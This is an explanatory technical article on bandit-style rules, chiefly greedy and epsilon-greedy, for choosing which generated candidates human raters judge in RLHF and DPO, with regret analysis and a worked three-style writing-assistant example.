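# Choosing which generated options a person is asked to judge: greedy, epsilon-greedy, softmax and Thompson sampling

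## The problem: many candidates, few judgments

A generative model can cheaply produce many outputs for the same request, but human judgment is slow and expensive. A system that learns from people's reactions therefore needs a selection rule, which decides which of the generated outputs (the candidates) a person (the rater) sees. The rater may be a paid annotator or an ordinary user of a chatbot or image generator.

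Greedy, epsilon-greedy, softmax and Thompson sampling are four selection rules that recur in the research literature on bandit problems. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) traces Thompson sampling to a 1933 proposal for clinical trials. A competing approach ignores how good a candidate looks and picks the ones whose judgments would give the system the most information.

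Systems ask people to judge answers because much of what makes an answer good is hard to define. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the origin of training on human feedback to such problems. This feedback is expensive to collect. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks, and expects the buyer to discard much of the data in the early batches. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which presents a pipeline for collecting such data, calls the choice of which response pairs to label a central bottleneck when the annotation budget is limited.

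### The feedback loop

Most systems of this kind run through the same cycle.

1. A prompt arrives, and the system generates several candidates for it.
2. The selection rule picks one or two of them.
3. The rater sees the selected candidates and reacts, with a like or dislike for a single candidate or a choice between two.
4. The system updates its estimates of what people prefer.
5. The next prompt arrives, and the selection rule works from the updated estimates.

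Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, ran this loop with Gemini Nano, a small Google language model. For each prompt, the model wrote 100 candidates, a selection rule picked two, and a simulated rater chose between them. Prompts went out in batches of 32. After each batch, the researchers trained a reward model (a model that learns from judgments to give any candidate a score) on the most recent choices, up to 3,200, and used the new scores to pick the next 32 pairs. In a later version of the experiment, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, generated 16 candidates per prompt and worked in batches of 64. They also updated the language model after every batch, so the candidates improved as the judgments came in. In both experiments, the rater was a larger reward model trained on real human feedback, so its choices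 match human choices only as well as that model predicts them.

Real raters give feedback in several formats. Lambert describes annotation screens that show two answers side by side, thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a single answer, and image generators such as Midjourney that offer several pictures and record which one the user picks. Some annotators use a scale of up to eight points to grade how strongly they prefer one answer, though developers usually reduce the grade to a win or loss before training. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives on the screen. A rater who sees two wrong answers will still pick one, and the system will record that answer as a win.

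The selection rule matters because raters give feedback only on the options they see. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a textbook, gives the example of a news site that shows each visitor one headline and records whether the visitor clicks. The site's data don't show whether the same visitor would have clicked on another headline. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) contrasts this with full feedback, where the learner sees after every round what each option would have earned, just as an investor can look up the prices of shares they did not buy. Feedback on generated text is far from full, because the rater judges only one of the 120 possible pairs from 16 candidates, or one of 4,950 from 100 candidates.

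A system with partial feedback also produces its own training data. If an option does badly in its first few showings and the selection rule drops it, the system collects no more evidence about it, and the low estimate stays even if it is wrong. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes the result as a competition between collecting informative data and earning high reward. Showing an option to learn about it is usually called exploration, and showing it because it already looks good is called exploitation.

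Many systems have no deliberate policy for choosing which options a person judges. Dwaracherla and colleagues called the standard practice of 2024 "passive exploration," in which the language model writes two different answers, the rater compares them, and earlier feedback plays no part in picking the pair. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes much the same practice, with the model's own randomness as the only source of variety.

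### Fixed options and fresh candidates

The loop takes two forms, and they call for different bookkeeping.

With fixed options, the system chooses repeatedly from the same short list, such as three writing styles or ten prompt templates. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) lists prompt selection among the parts of a language-model system that suit this approach. Each option has a record of how often raters have seen it and how often they liked it. A judgment changes only the record of the option shown. The number of showings also indicates how reliable the share of likes is, since 600 likes in 800 showings is much stronger evidence than 6 in 8.

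When candidates are freshly generated for each prompt, the same text will probably never come up again, so a separate record for each candidate would hold at most one entry. The reward model replaces these records. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns the model's internal representation of a prompt and an answer into a single number, the score. Because the same parameters score every candidate, a judgment on one shifts the scores of others. If raters keep preferring short answers to tax questions, short answers to questions about pensions will probably score higher too.

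The drawback of this generality is that an ordinary reward model returns a score with no count of the judgments it is based on. A score of 1.3 may rest on thousands of similar judgments or on none. Estimating how uncertain the score is requires additional methods.

The two forms overlap. A prompt template is a fixed option, but it produces different text on each use. A system that keeps a record for the template averages over all of that text, which works as long as the template matters more than the random variation between its outputs.

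### From choices to scores: the Bradley-Terry model

A reward model has to turn choices between pairs into scores for single candidates. Nearly all the work on fresh candidates does this with the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that each candidate i has a score r(i), and that the chance of a rater preferring i to j is

P(i over j) = exp(r(i)) / [exp(r(i)) + exp(r(j))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(i) − r(j)))].

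Suppose one answer has a score of 2 and another a score of 1. For this difference of 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), about 0.73, so raters should prefer the higher-scored answer roughly 73 times in 100. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95.

Lambert stresses that only the difference between scores matters. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 0.73. So the scores have no natural zero, and comparing the scores of answers to different prompts means little, because the scores come from comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

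Training uses the same formula to fit the scores to raters' choices. For each judged pair, the developer computes the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice, then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picks the answer with score 2 and 1.31 if the rater picks the other answer, and the larger loss leads to a larger correction to the scores.

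### RLHF and DPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these scores to change the language model. Lambert divides it into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The last step normally includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because the reward model is reliable only for text similar to what raters have judged.

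Versions of RLHF differ in when the judgments are collected. In offline RLHF, as Asghari and colleagues define it, the starting model writes all the answers and people judge them before a reward model is fitted, so no selection can use earlier feedback. Periodic RLHF repeats this process in rounds, each using answers from the latest model. Their rounds lasted 400 batches, or 25,600 choices. Online RLHF updates both the answering model and the reward model after every batch. A selection rule that learns during collection needs feedback along the way, so it suits online RLHF best.

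Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the RLHF objective, including the penalty, has an exact solution in which the language model's probabilities imply the scores. The implied score of an answer is β × log(p / p₀), where p is the answer's probability under the current model, p₀ is its probability under a fixed reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The full expression has one more term, which is very hard to compute, but it depends only on the prompt and so cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only the difference between two answers' scores. Developers can therefore train the language model directly on preference pairs, with the same loss they would otherwise use to train a reward model.

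The original DPO recipe trains on a fixed set of pairs. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) describes an online variant. In each round, the current model writes several candidates per prompt, a selector picks pairs of candidates, a judge labels the pairs, and a DPO update follows. The selection step is the same as in RLHF with a reward model.

### Two settings called temperature

The word "temperature" has two meanings in this loop. A language model writes by drawing one token (a word or part of a word) after another from a probability distribution, and its sampling temperature controls how often it draws a token other than the most likely one. Selection temperature applies later, once the candidates exist and have scores, and controls how strongly the softmax rule favours higher-scored candidates in choosing which to show.

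Word sampling thus determines how varied the pool is, and selection temperature does not affect it. When Asghari and colleagues measured final performance, their model always took the single most likely token, which yields the same answer every time. To collect feedback, they let it draw from the five most likely tokens, because otherwise all sixteen candidates would have been identical and the rater's choice would have carried no information.

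### The bandit problem and two kinds of regret

With fixed options, the loop is a bandit problem, a repeated choice among options whose payoffs can be learned only by trying them. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines with different, unknown payout rates and must work out which to play while paying for every pull.

Researchers measure performance by regret, the quality lost through not choosing the best option. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, distinguish two versions. Write m for the true like rate of the best option and m(t) for that of the option shown in round t. Cumulative regret after n rounds is the sum

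[m − m(1)] + [m − m(2)] + … + [m − m(n)].

Simple regret depends only on the option the system settles on when it stops learning. If that option has true like rate s, the simple regret is m − s, however poor the options the system showed earlier.

They illustrate the two measures with product testing. In a trial for a severe disease, the test subjects are patients who need a cure and every wrong treatment does harm, so cumulative regret is the proper measure. A manufacturer that tests several skin cream formulas before launch cares about the formula it finally sells, so the proper measure is simple regret. A rule that does well on one measure can do badly on the other.

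Regret is harder to calculate when the rater sees a pair of options, because someone has to decide which of the two counts. The Stanford course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* gives two conventions. Strong regret counts the worse option in the pair, while weak regret counts the better one and is therefore zero whenever the pair includes the best option.

### Three options with uneven records

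For example, a writing assistant can answer in three styles, A, B and C, and shows one at a time. Users have given eleven judgments so far.

| Option | Times shown | Times liked | Estimated like rate | True like rate (hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 0.70 | 0.6 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.7 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.4 |

The estimated like rate is (likes + 1) / (shows + 2), which gives 7/10 for A, 2/4 for B and 1/3 for C. This is the same as starting every option with one imaginary like and one imaginary dislike. Russo and colleagues derive the same figure by assuming that, before any feedback, every like rate between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. The correction matters most for options that have been shown only a few times. C's raw share of likes is zero, but one unhappy user is poor evidence that nobody will ever like the style.

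The system has the first four columns but not the last. B is the best style, but it has been shown only a few times and its estimate is well below A's. Chance can easily produce such a gap. An option with a true like rate of 0.7 gets exactly one like from two showings 42% of the time, and an option with a rate of 0.6 gets six or more likes from eight showings nearly a third of the time.

Someone who knew the true rates could work out the regret. On average, each showing of A gets 0.1 fewer likes than a showing of B, and each showing of C gets 0.3 fewer. The cumulative regret of the eleven showings so far is 8 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.3, or 1.1 likes. If the developers stopped here and adopted A for good, the simple regret would be 0.1, or about a hundred lost likes over the next thousand users.

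The estimates also differ in how much one more judgment would change them. One more like would raise B from 0.50 to 0.60, and one more dislike would lower it to 0.40. The same outcomes would move A from 0.70 to 0.73 or 0.64. B would need three likes in a row to pass A's current 0.70, because two would bring it only to 0.67.

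## Greedy: always show the option that looks best

The greedy rule always shows the option with the highest current estimate. It has no settings to tune and needs no measure of uncertainty. In the writing assistant, A has the highest estimate, at 0.70, so the next user sees A.

Almost every later user will also see A. As judgments come in, A's estimate will settle near its true rate of 0.6, while B's stays at 0.50 as long as B isn't shown. B will return only if A has a bad run. A's estimate stays above 0.50 as long as A has more likes than dislikes, and it currently has six likes and two dislikes, a lead of four. Each showing widens that lead by one with probability 0.6 and narrows it by one with probability 0.4. By the gambler's ruin formula, a standard result about random walks, the chance that the lead ever disappears is (0.4 / 0.6)⁴, or about 0.20. There is therefore about an 80% chance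 that A's estimate never falls to B's, in which case users never again see B, the best of the three styles.

With fresh candidates, greedy selection still shows the rater the one with the top score, or the top two if the system asks for a comparison. If the reward model underrates a whole kind of answer, such as short ones, those answers rarely reach the top of the pool, so raters rarely get the chance to correct the error. Judgments on other answers may correct it, but the greedy rule doesn't ensure this.

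### Lock-in and linear regret

The smallest example of the problem has two options, with true like rates of 0.6 and 0.5. The system shows each option once, then always shows the one with the higher raw share of likes so far.

The better option gets a dislike on its one trial with probability 0.4, and the worse option gets a like with probability 0.5, so both happen with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The better option's share of likes is then 0 out of 1. The worse option already has one like, so its share stays above 0 however many dislikes follow, and the system keeps showing it forever.

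In those runs every showing loses an average of 0.1 likes, so the average loss over all runs is at least 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 likes per showing, or at least 20 likes after a thousand showings and 200 after ten thousand. Cumulative regret grows in proportion to the number of showings, which researchers call linear regret. This is the worst growth rate possible here, the same as for a rule that picks options at random for ever. The loss in any one run depends heavily on luck. With probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, the first two trials go the other way, and greedy shows the better option for ever with no further loss.

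Adding the imaginary like and dislike helps a little. The better option's estimate after its dislike is then 1/3 instead of 0, and the worse option has about a 24% chance of a run bad enough to bring it down to that level. This lowers the probability of permanent lock-in through this route from 0.20 to about 0.15. More initial trials help too, but slowly. After ten trials each, the worse option still has more likes than the better one about a quarter of the time, although its average can fall later.

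Lock-in also happens beyond this example. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) models a sequence of people who each pick whatever looks best from earlier people's results, so together they follow the greedy rule. It gives the first general results on how often the rule fails. A later paper, *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026), summarises subsequent findings that the rule still fails with substantial probability even when every option starts with many samples, and that it typically has some chance of failing when the options are separate and few assumptions link them.

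Greedy can still fail when a judgment on one option also carries information about others, as it does with a reward model. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) shows that in linear bandits, where an option's quality is a weighted sum of its features, greedy has linear regret for almost all problem instances, at least from some starting data. This result applies to a fixed set of options, where the choice doesn't vary with the prompt or user.

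### Many options

The case for greedy is stronger when there are many options. Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues (2020), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms*, studied a version that tries every option once and then always picks the one with the highest average. Greedy locks in to a poor option only if every good option has bad luck early on, which happens often with two options but is very unlikely with hundreds.

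Their argument uses the probability that an option's running average never falls to a given threshold. For a threshold of 0.8, they prove that an option with a true like rate of 0.9 or more has at least a 0.20 chance of staying above the threshold forever. If twenty options are that good, the chance that all twenty averages fall to 0.8 at some point is at most 0.8²⁰, about 1%. As long as one of them stays above 0.8, greedy will abandon any option whose average drops below 0.8. Greedy therefore stops showing poor options quickly and ends up on a good option, though not necessarily the best.

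For like-or-dislike feedback, Bayati and colleagues bound the average regret of greedy with k options and T showings. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, it grows no faster than the larger of k and T/k. The first term is the regret from trying every option once, and the second is the regret from settling on an option that isn't the best. The two are equal when k is about √T, which is 100 options for 10,000 showings, and regret is then of order √T. No rule can achieve a lower order with that many options. If there are more than √T options, the developer should draw about √T of them at random and ignore the rest. The result assumes that near-perfect options are reasonably common, as they are when every like rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

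In simulations, this subsampled greedy rule beat every alternative tested, including Thompson sampling and several optimistic rules, which add a bonus to the estimates of options with little data. Those rules kept choosing mediocre options to confirm that they were mediocre. But greedy's performance depended heavily on the number of options. In an experiment with real contexts and artificial rewards, it did well with 300 options and much worse with 8.

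In *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Jedor and Louëdec (2021) go further, arguing that greedy offers the best compromise between guarantees, practical performance and computational demands for many problems of interest. They add that its theoretical disadvantage shrinks when the system runs for a shorter time, because exploration then has fewer later showings to improve.

This advice may be reasonable for a developer with a hundred prompt templates, but not for the writing assistant with three styles. The argument also doesn't carry over directly to a pool of a hundred fresh candidates, because it depends on a good option surviving repeated trials, and a fresh candidate gets at most one trial.

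### Varied contexts

Greedy can also explore by accident when the best-looking option changes from one request to the next. Suppose the assistant estimates each style's quality separately for condolence letters and party invitations. If A looks better for letters and B for invitations, the system keeps showing and learning about both styles while always choosing the one that looks better for the request.

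Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, worked out when this is enough. They were motivated partly by settings where exploration is hard to justify, such as medicine, where it can mean giving a patient a treatment other than the one that looks best. In their model, a list of numbers describes each context, and each option has its own unknown weights. An option's expected reward is the weighted sum of the context's numbers. Greedy estimates the weights from past results and picks the option with the highest predicted reward for the current context.

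They need a condition called covariate diversity. Whichever flat boundary through the origin divides the possible contexts in two, the contexts on each side must occur often enough and still vary in every direction. With two options, the estimated weights always define such a boundary, with a different option looking better on each side. Covariate diversity therefore guarantees each option at least a fixed probability of selection in every round, however wrong the current estimates are. It also guarantees that each option is shown in varied contexts, which the system needs to estimate all of that option's weights.

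Under this condition and some standard assumptions, they prove that the regret of greedy with two options grows only with the logarithm of T, the best rate any rule can achieve in this setting. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) shows that, under similar diversity conditions, greedy almost matches the best average regret rate of any algorithm on the same problem.

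The condition is demanding, though. It fails whenever the estimates can make one option look better for every context that occurs, because greedy then never shows the other. This would happen to the writing assistant if A looked better for both letters and invitations. When diversity fails, or when there are more than two options, Bastani and colleagues can prove only that greedy succeeds with some probability. In the remaining runs it can lock in on a worse option, which makes the average regret linear again. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* also finds that greedy fails for almost all instances if rewards vary smoothly with context but follow no linear formula.

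Greedy often does better in practice than these warnings suggest. Bastani and colleagues cite a comparison by Bietti and others on 524 public datasets, in which greedy had lower cumulative regret than a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400. A developer usually can't tell in advance which kind of problem they have, so Bastani and colleagues propose a safeguard called Greedy-First. It starts out greedy, tests whether the data for each option are varied enough, and switches to an ordinary exploring algorithm if they aren't.

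### What "greedy sampling" means in RLHF

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses "greedy" for a different rule from the one described so far in this section, although its result seems to support greedy selection in language-model training more directly than any other.

They start from the usual RLHF objective, with its penalty for distance from a reference model. Write π(a|x) for the probability that the language model gives answer a to prompt x, π₀(a|x) for the same probability under the reference model, and R(x, a) for the answer's true score, between 0 and 1. The value of a model is the average, over prompts and the model's own answers, of

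R(x, a) − (1/η) × log[π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)].

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The setting η is the inverse of DPO's penalty strength β, so a larger η lets the model move further from the reference to reach higher scores.

By the same exact solution that DPO uses, the best model gives each answer a probability proportional to

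π₀(a|x) × exp(η × R(x, a)).

Since scores lie between 0 and 1, the exponential factor and the sum that rescales the probabilities to add up to 1 both lie between 1 and exp(η). The ratio π(a|x) / π₀(a|x) therefore lies between exp(−η) and exp(η). At η = 1, every answer keeps at least 37% of its original probability and gets at most 2.7 times as much.

The algorithm of Wu and colleagues puts estimated scores into the same formula. In each round:

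1. A prompt arrives, and the current model draws the first answer at random from its distribution.
2. The reference model draws the second answer.
3. The rater picks one of the two.
4. The system refits its scores to all the choices so far and recomputes the model's distribution from the formula.

The procedure is greedy only in that it uses the estimated scores without adding a bonus for uncertainty. Kang (2026) states in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* that "greedy" does not mean the system selects responses deterministically.

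The difference is large in the writing assistant example. Suppose the reference model uses the three styles equally often, and treat the estimates 0.70, 0.50 and 0.33 as scores. At η = 1, the first answer would be in style A only about 40% of the time and in style C about 28% of the time. The second answer would be in each style a third of the time. Style B would appear in about 55% of pairs, whereas under the strict greedy rule it would probably never appear again. This rule has the form of a softmax with weights from the reference model.

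### The logarithmic bound and its limits

For this procedure, Wu and colleagues prove that cumulative regret over T rounds is, with high probability, at most of order

exp(η) × d × log(N × T / δ).

N is the number of scoring functions the system considers, which must include the true one, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. The eluder dimension, d, roughly measures how often new data can still differ from what a learner choosing among those functions would predict. The bound grows with log T, while the standard worst case for bandits without the penalty is √T. Going from a thousand rounds to a million doubles log T but multiplies √T by about 32. Earlier work had reached the logarithmic rate in the Bradley-Terry setting only with optimistic rules, which often require heavy computation. Wu and colleagues also prove a logarithmic bound for a more general model in which preferences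 need not come from scores.

Lock-in does not occur because the ratio is bounded. However badly the system underrates an answer, that answer keeps at least exp(−η) times its reference probability, so raters continue to see it and the estimate can recover. The reference model also supplies half of all answers, regardless of what the system has learned.

Regret also has a special meaning here. It is the shortfall in the penalised objective relative to a model that itself sometimes gives inferior answers to stay close to the reference. A system that always showed the top candidate would violate the bounded ratio on which the proof depends, so the theorem does not support that practice.

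Wu and colleagues ran a small simulation, with six fixed answers, contexts of five random numbers, η = 1 and five repeats. In the Bradley-Terry version, they compared greedy sampling with an optimistic rule at two bonus sizes. The regret curves had much the same shape, but greedy sampling ended with slightly higher regret. They attribute the gap to the worse constant in their bound.

That constant grows quickly with η. The main theorems show a factor of exp(η), but Wang, Hong and Wang (2026) point out in *When Greedy Sampling Explores* that the detailed proof for the Bradley-Terry model gives η × exp(2η). That second factor is about 7 at η = 1 and about 110,000 at η = 5. These are upper limits, not predictions, but they indicate where the guarantee stops being useful. Wang and colleagues removed d from the bound but kept the exponential factor. By their analysis, greedy sampling has the better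 guarantee when the penalty is strong, and optimism does when it is weak.

They also tested this in a simulation with three contexts, three options and 5,000 rounds, trying ten values of η from 0.5 to 2,000. The feedback was a numerical reward for an option rather than a preference between two options. At small and moderate η, greedy sampling had much lower regret than the optimistic rule, a better result than in the experiment by Wu and colleagues. As η rose, the distribution concentrated on the option with the highest estimate, greedy sampling could get stuck on inferior options, and the optimistic rule did better. As η goes to infinity, greedy sampling approaches always showing the top-scored option, but lock-in can already occur at large finite values.

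No rule can keep the logarithmic rate if the penalty is weak enough. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) proves that once η exceeds roughly √(T/K), where K is the number of options, every algorithm has regret of order √(KT) on some problem. Other guarantees for greedy sampling again depend on diversity. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) assumes sufficiently varied features and acknowledges that this assumption may be too restrictive for RLHF in general.

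Using the top-scored answer makes sense once learning is over. Kang keeps the randomised collection but measures regret only for the answer with the highest learned score, which is close to simple regret. If the best answer always leads the runner-up by some minimum margin, the total of this regret stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs. In a rerun of the six-answer experiment with 50 repeats, the loss from using the top-scored answer fell almost to zero well before round 100. Kang had selected a problem with a clear margin between the best answer and the next, so close contests would probably take longer. Both answers in each pair were random draws from the current model throughout the run, so the system identified the best answer from raters' choices collected while it kept showing the others.

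## Epsilon-greedy: mostly the favourite, sometimes a random option

Epsilon-greedy adds occasional random choices to the greedy rule. At each showing, the system picks the favourite (the option with the highest current estimate) with probability 1 − ε. Otherwise it picks at random from all the options, with each option equally likely. The developer chooses ε (epsilon), usually between 0.05 and 0.2.

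The random draw normally includes the favourite, so with k options the favourite appears with probability 1 − ε + ε/k and each other option with probability ε/k (*Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems*, 2014). At ε = 0.1, the writing assistant shows style A to the next user with probability 0.9 + 0.1/3, or 93.3%, and styles B and C with probability 3.3% each.

While A leads, B therefore comes up about once in every 30 showings. This is slow, but B never stops being shown, so A can't be locked in permanently. If A led for the next 600 showings, B would collect about 20 more judgments. On average, B's estimate would rise to about 0.67 and A's would fall to about 0.60, so B will probably take the lead before then.

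Random showings lose few extra likes during this period. A random draw loses (0.1 + 0 + 0.3)/3, or about 0.133 likes on average, and showing A would lose 0.1 anyway, so the extra loss is about 3 likes per 1,000 showings. The extra loss rises once B is the favourite, because showing the favourite then loses nothing. Averaged over all showings, the random ones lose 0.1 × 0.133 likes per showing, or about 13 per 1,000, for as long as ε stays at 0.1. C accounts for 10 of the 13.

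Cumulative regret therefore grows linearly, as it does under greedy, but much more slowly. Greedy has about an 80% chance of never returning to B, so on average across all runs it loses at least 80 likes per 1,000 showings.

### Lowering epsilon over time

Developers can show fewer random options over time by lowering ε as judgments accumulate, which is called decay. Linear decay subtracts the same amount after each showing until ε reaches zero. Exponential decay multiplies ε by a constant just below one. Other schedules set ε to a constant divided by n, the number of the current showing, or by a power of n.

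These schedules differ greatly in how many random showings they produce:

| Schedule | Random showings in the first 1,000 | Random showings in the first 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.1 | 100 | 100,000 |
| Linear, from 1 to 0 over 1,000 showings | 500 | 500 |
| Exponential, from 1, multiplied by 0.99 each time | 100 | 100 |
| 1/n | 7 | 14 |
| 1/n^(1/3) | 149 | 15,000 |

If ε decays too fast, the system becomes greedy before it has learned enough. The exponential schedule in the table gives each of the three styles about 33 random showings and then almost none. After 33 trials each, A would still have more likes than B about one time in six. With a multiplier of 0.9, each style would get only about three random showings. The plain 1/n schedule never stops exploring, but it gives only 14 random showings in a million, which is far too few to correct an early mistake.

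If ε decays too slowly, the system keeps exploring after it no longer needs to. Each random showing loses a roughly constant amount on average, so regret grows at least as fast as the number of random showings. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) uses this argument to show that regret is at least of order log T for schedules proportional to 1/n and of order T^α for schedules proportional to 1/n^(1−α). Some developers stop the decay at a floor such as 0.01. Every option is then still shown occasionally, but regret grows linearly again, at about 1.3 likes per 1,000 showings in the example.

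Two textbooks give ways to set ε without knowing how far apart the options are. If the developer knows the total number of showings T in advance, *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* recommends a fixed ε roughly proportional to 1/T^(1/3), so a run eight times as long needs about half the ε. If T is unknown, *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* reduces ε roughly as 1/n^(1/3), with a correction for the number of options. Regret then grows roughly as n^(2/3), which is slower than linear growth but much faster than logarithmic growth.

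Decaying ε may not help much in practice. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* cites an earlier comparison by Vermorel and Mohri that found no practical advantage in it, and uses only fixed values of ε in its own experiments.

### A schedule with logarithmic regret

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, worked out how to scale a 1/n schedule so that it explores enough. They set

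ε(n) = min(1, cK / (d²n)),

where K is the number of options, c is a positive constant and d is a lower bound on the gap between the true like rates of the best and second-best options. The square appears because it takes a number of trials proportional to 1/d² to tell apart two rates that differ by d. With suitable settings, regret grows only with the logarithm of n.

Their theorem requires at least two options, rewards between 0 and 1, and a d no larger than the smallest gap. Counting a like as 1 and a dislike as 0 meets the second condition. In the writing assistant, the gap between B and A is 0.1, so d can be at most 0.1.

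The theorem gives an upper limit on the probability of choosing any particular inferior option for showing n. The limit is the sum of c/(d²n) and two other terms. For logarithmic regret, those two terms must shrink faster than 1/n, which they do if c/(5d²) and c/2 are both greater than 1. Auer and colleagues suggest c > 5, which is enough for every possible d. Here c = 5 also works, because the two quantities are 100 and 2.5.

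With K = 3, d = 0.1 and c = 5, cK/d² is 5 × 3/0.01, or 1,500. The formula therefore keeps ε at 1 for the first 1,500 showings, all of which are random. These showings lose about 200 likes, while a system stuck on A would lose 150 over the same period. The printed theorem is stated for cK/d showings onward, which would be 150, but its proof uses cK/d². Even after 1,500 showings, the upper limit on the probability is uninformative until about showing 15,000, because it stays above 1.

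After the random phase, ε falls to 0.15 at 10,000 showings and 0.015 at 100,000. Random showings alone lose about 580 likes by 10,000 showings and 1,040 by 100,000, compared with 133 and 1,333 when ε is fixed at 0.1. The logarithmic schedule loses fewer likes this way only after about 73,000 showings.

The developer also has to choose d without knowing the gap. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) makes this objection and adds that a good value of c is hard to find. If d is too high, the guarantee no longer applies, but halving it to 0.05 as a precaution would lengthen the random phase to 6,000 showings.

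*Adaptive Sequential Experiments with Unknown Information Arrival Processes* (2019) tested wrong guesses of the gap in simulations where the true gap was 0.2. It used a version of the schedule that also accounts for information from outside the experiment. A guess of 0.05 led to too much exploration and extra regret in every case. Guesses above 0.2 reduced regret when plenty of outside information arrived, but could lead to high regret when little did.

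In their experiments, Auer and colleagues gave the schedule the true gap and searched for the best c for each of seven sets of like rates. They averaged the results over 100 runs of 100,000 showings each. With this tuning, the schedule almost always did better than two optimistic rules. But no single c worked reasonably well on all seven sets, and performance usually fell quickly when c was wrong. One of the optimistic rules did about as well in most cases without knowing the gap, which makes it the safer choice for a developer who can't search for the best c.

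### Low requirements and wasted showings

The best argument for epsilon-greedy is that it needs no estimate of uncertainty, so an ordinary reward model is enough. It also shows each option with an exactly known probability, which analysts can later use to correct their estimates for some options being shown more often than others.

With a fixed ε, the system never stops checking any option. When each prompt gets new candidates, this applies to kinds of answer rather than individual texts. If short answers make up 5% of the pool, they get 5% of the random showings, or 0.5% of all showings at ε = 0.1, however low the reward model scores them.

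This continued checking is useful if people's preferences change, but the system may still react slowly. Suppose A has 600 likes from 1,000 showings, and its true like rate drops to 0.3. A plain average would need another 500 showings of A to fall to 0.5. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) proves that when a system uses plain averages and the best option changes once, the worst-case regret over T showings is at least T/8, whatever the value of ε. With a higher ε, the system detects the change sooner but shows more random options. Giving recent judgments more weight than old ones also shortens the delay.

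The main objection to epsilon-greedy is that the random draw doesn't use anything the system has learned, so hopeless options get as many trials as promising ones. While A leads, the writing assistant tries C as often as B, and once B leads, it tries C as often as A.

A theorem that Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 helps show how much this wastes. It sets the minimum number of times that any reliable learning rule must, in the long run, show each inferior option. For the true like rates in the example, the minimum is about 44 × ln n showings for A and 5 × ln n for C, which is much easier to rule out. The schedule with c = 5 and d = 0.1 adds about 500 × ln n random showings of each, so its regret grows about 33 times as fast as the theoretical minimum. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) also notes that the bound for this schedule, which grows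 as K × ln n / d², depends suboptimally on d.

The waste also shows up in the experiments by Auer and colleagues, where epsilon-greedy did well with two clear exceptions. Both had ten options. In one, the best option had a like rate of 0.9 and the others ranged from 0.6 to 0.8. In the other, one option had a like rate of 0.55 and the remaining nine had 0.45. Auer and colleagues attribute both exceptions to the uniform random draw, which does the most harm when there are several inferior options of very different quality.

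A long list of options also leaves few random showings for each one. With a hundred prompt templates and ε = 0.1, each template other than the favourite gets about one showing in a thousand, including any that might turn out to be better.

### Pairs: the favourite and a random rival

When raters compare two options, the system can show the favourite next to a random rival. Every judgment then tests the favourite, and the system still explores some even without an ε because the rival is random. In the writing assistant, B and C would each appear in half of the comparisons while A is the favourite.

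Once B is the favourite, weak regret is zero because it counts only B. Strong regret counts the rival, so it averages (0.1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.2 per comparison, or 200 likes per 1,000 comparisons.

*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* analyses a similar design, in which the current best model supplies one answer and a fixed exploration policy supplies the other. Only the first answer counts towards regret, because the developer will eventually deploy only the model that wrote it. Regret then grows no faster than the square of log T, even if preferences are circular (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), which the Bradley-Terry model can't represent.

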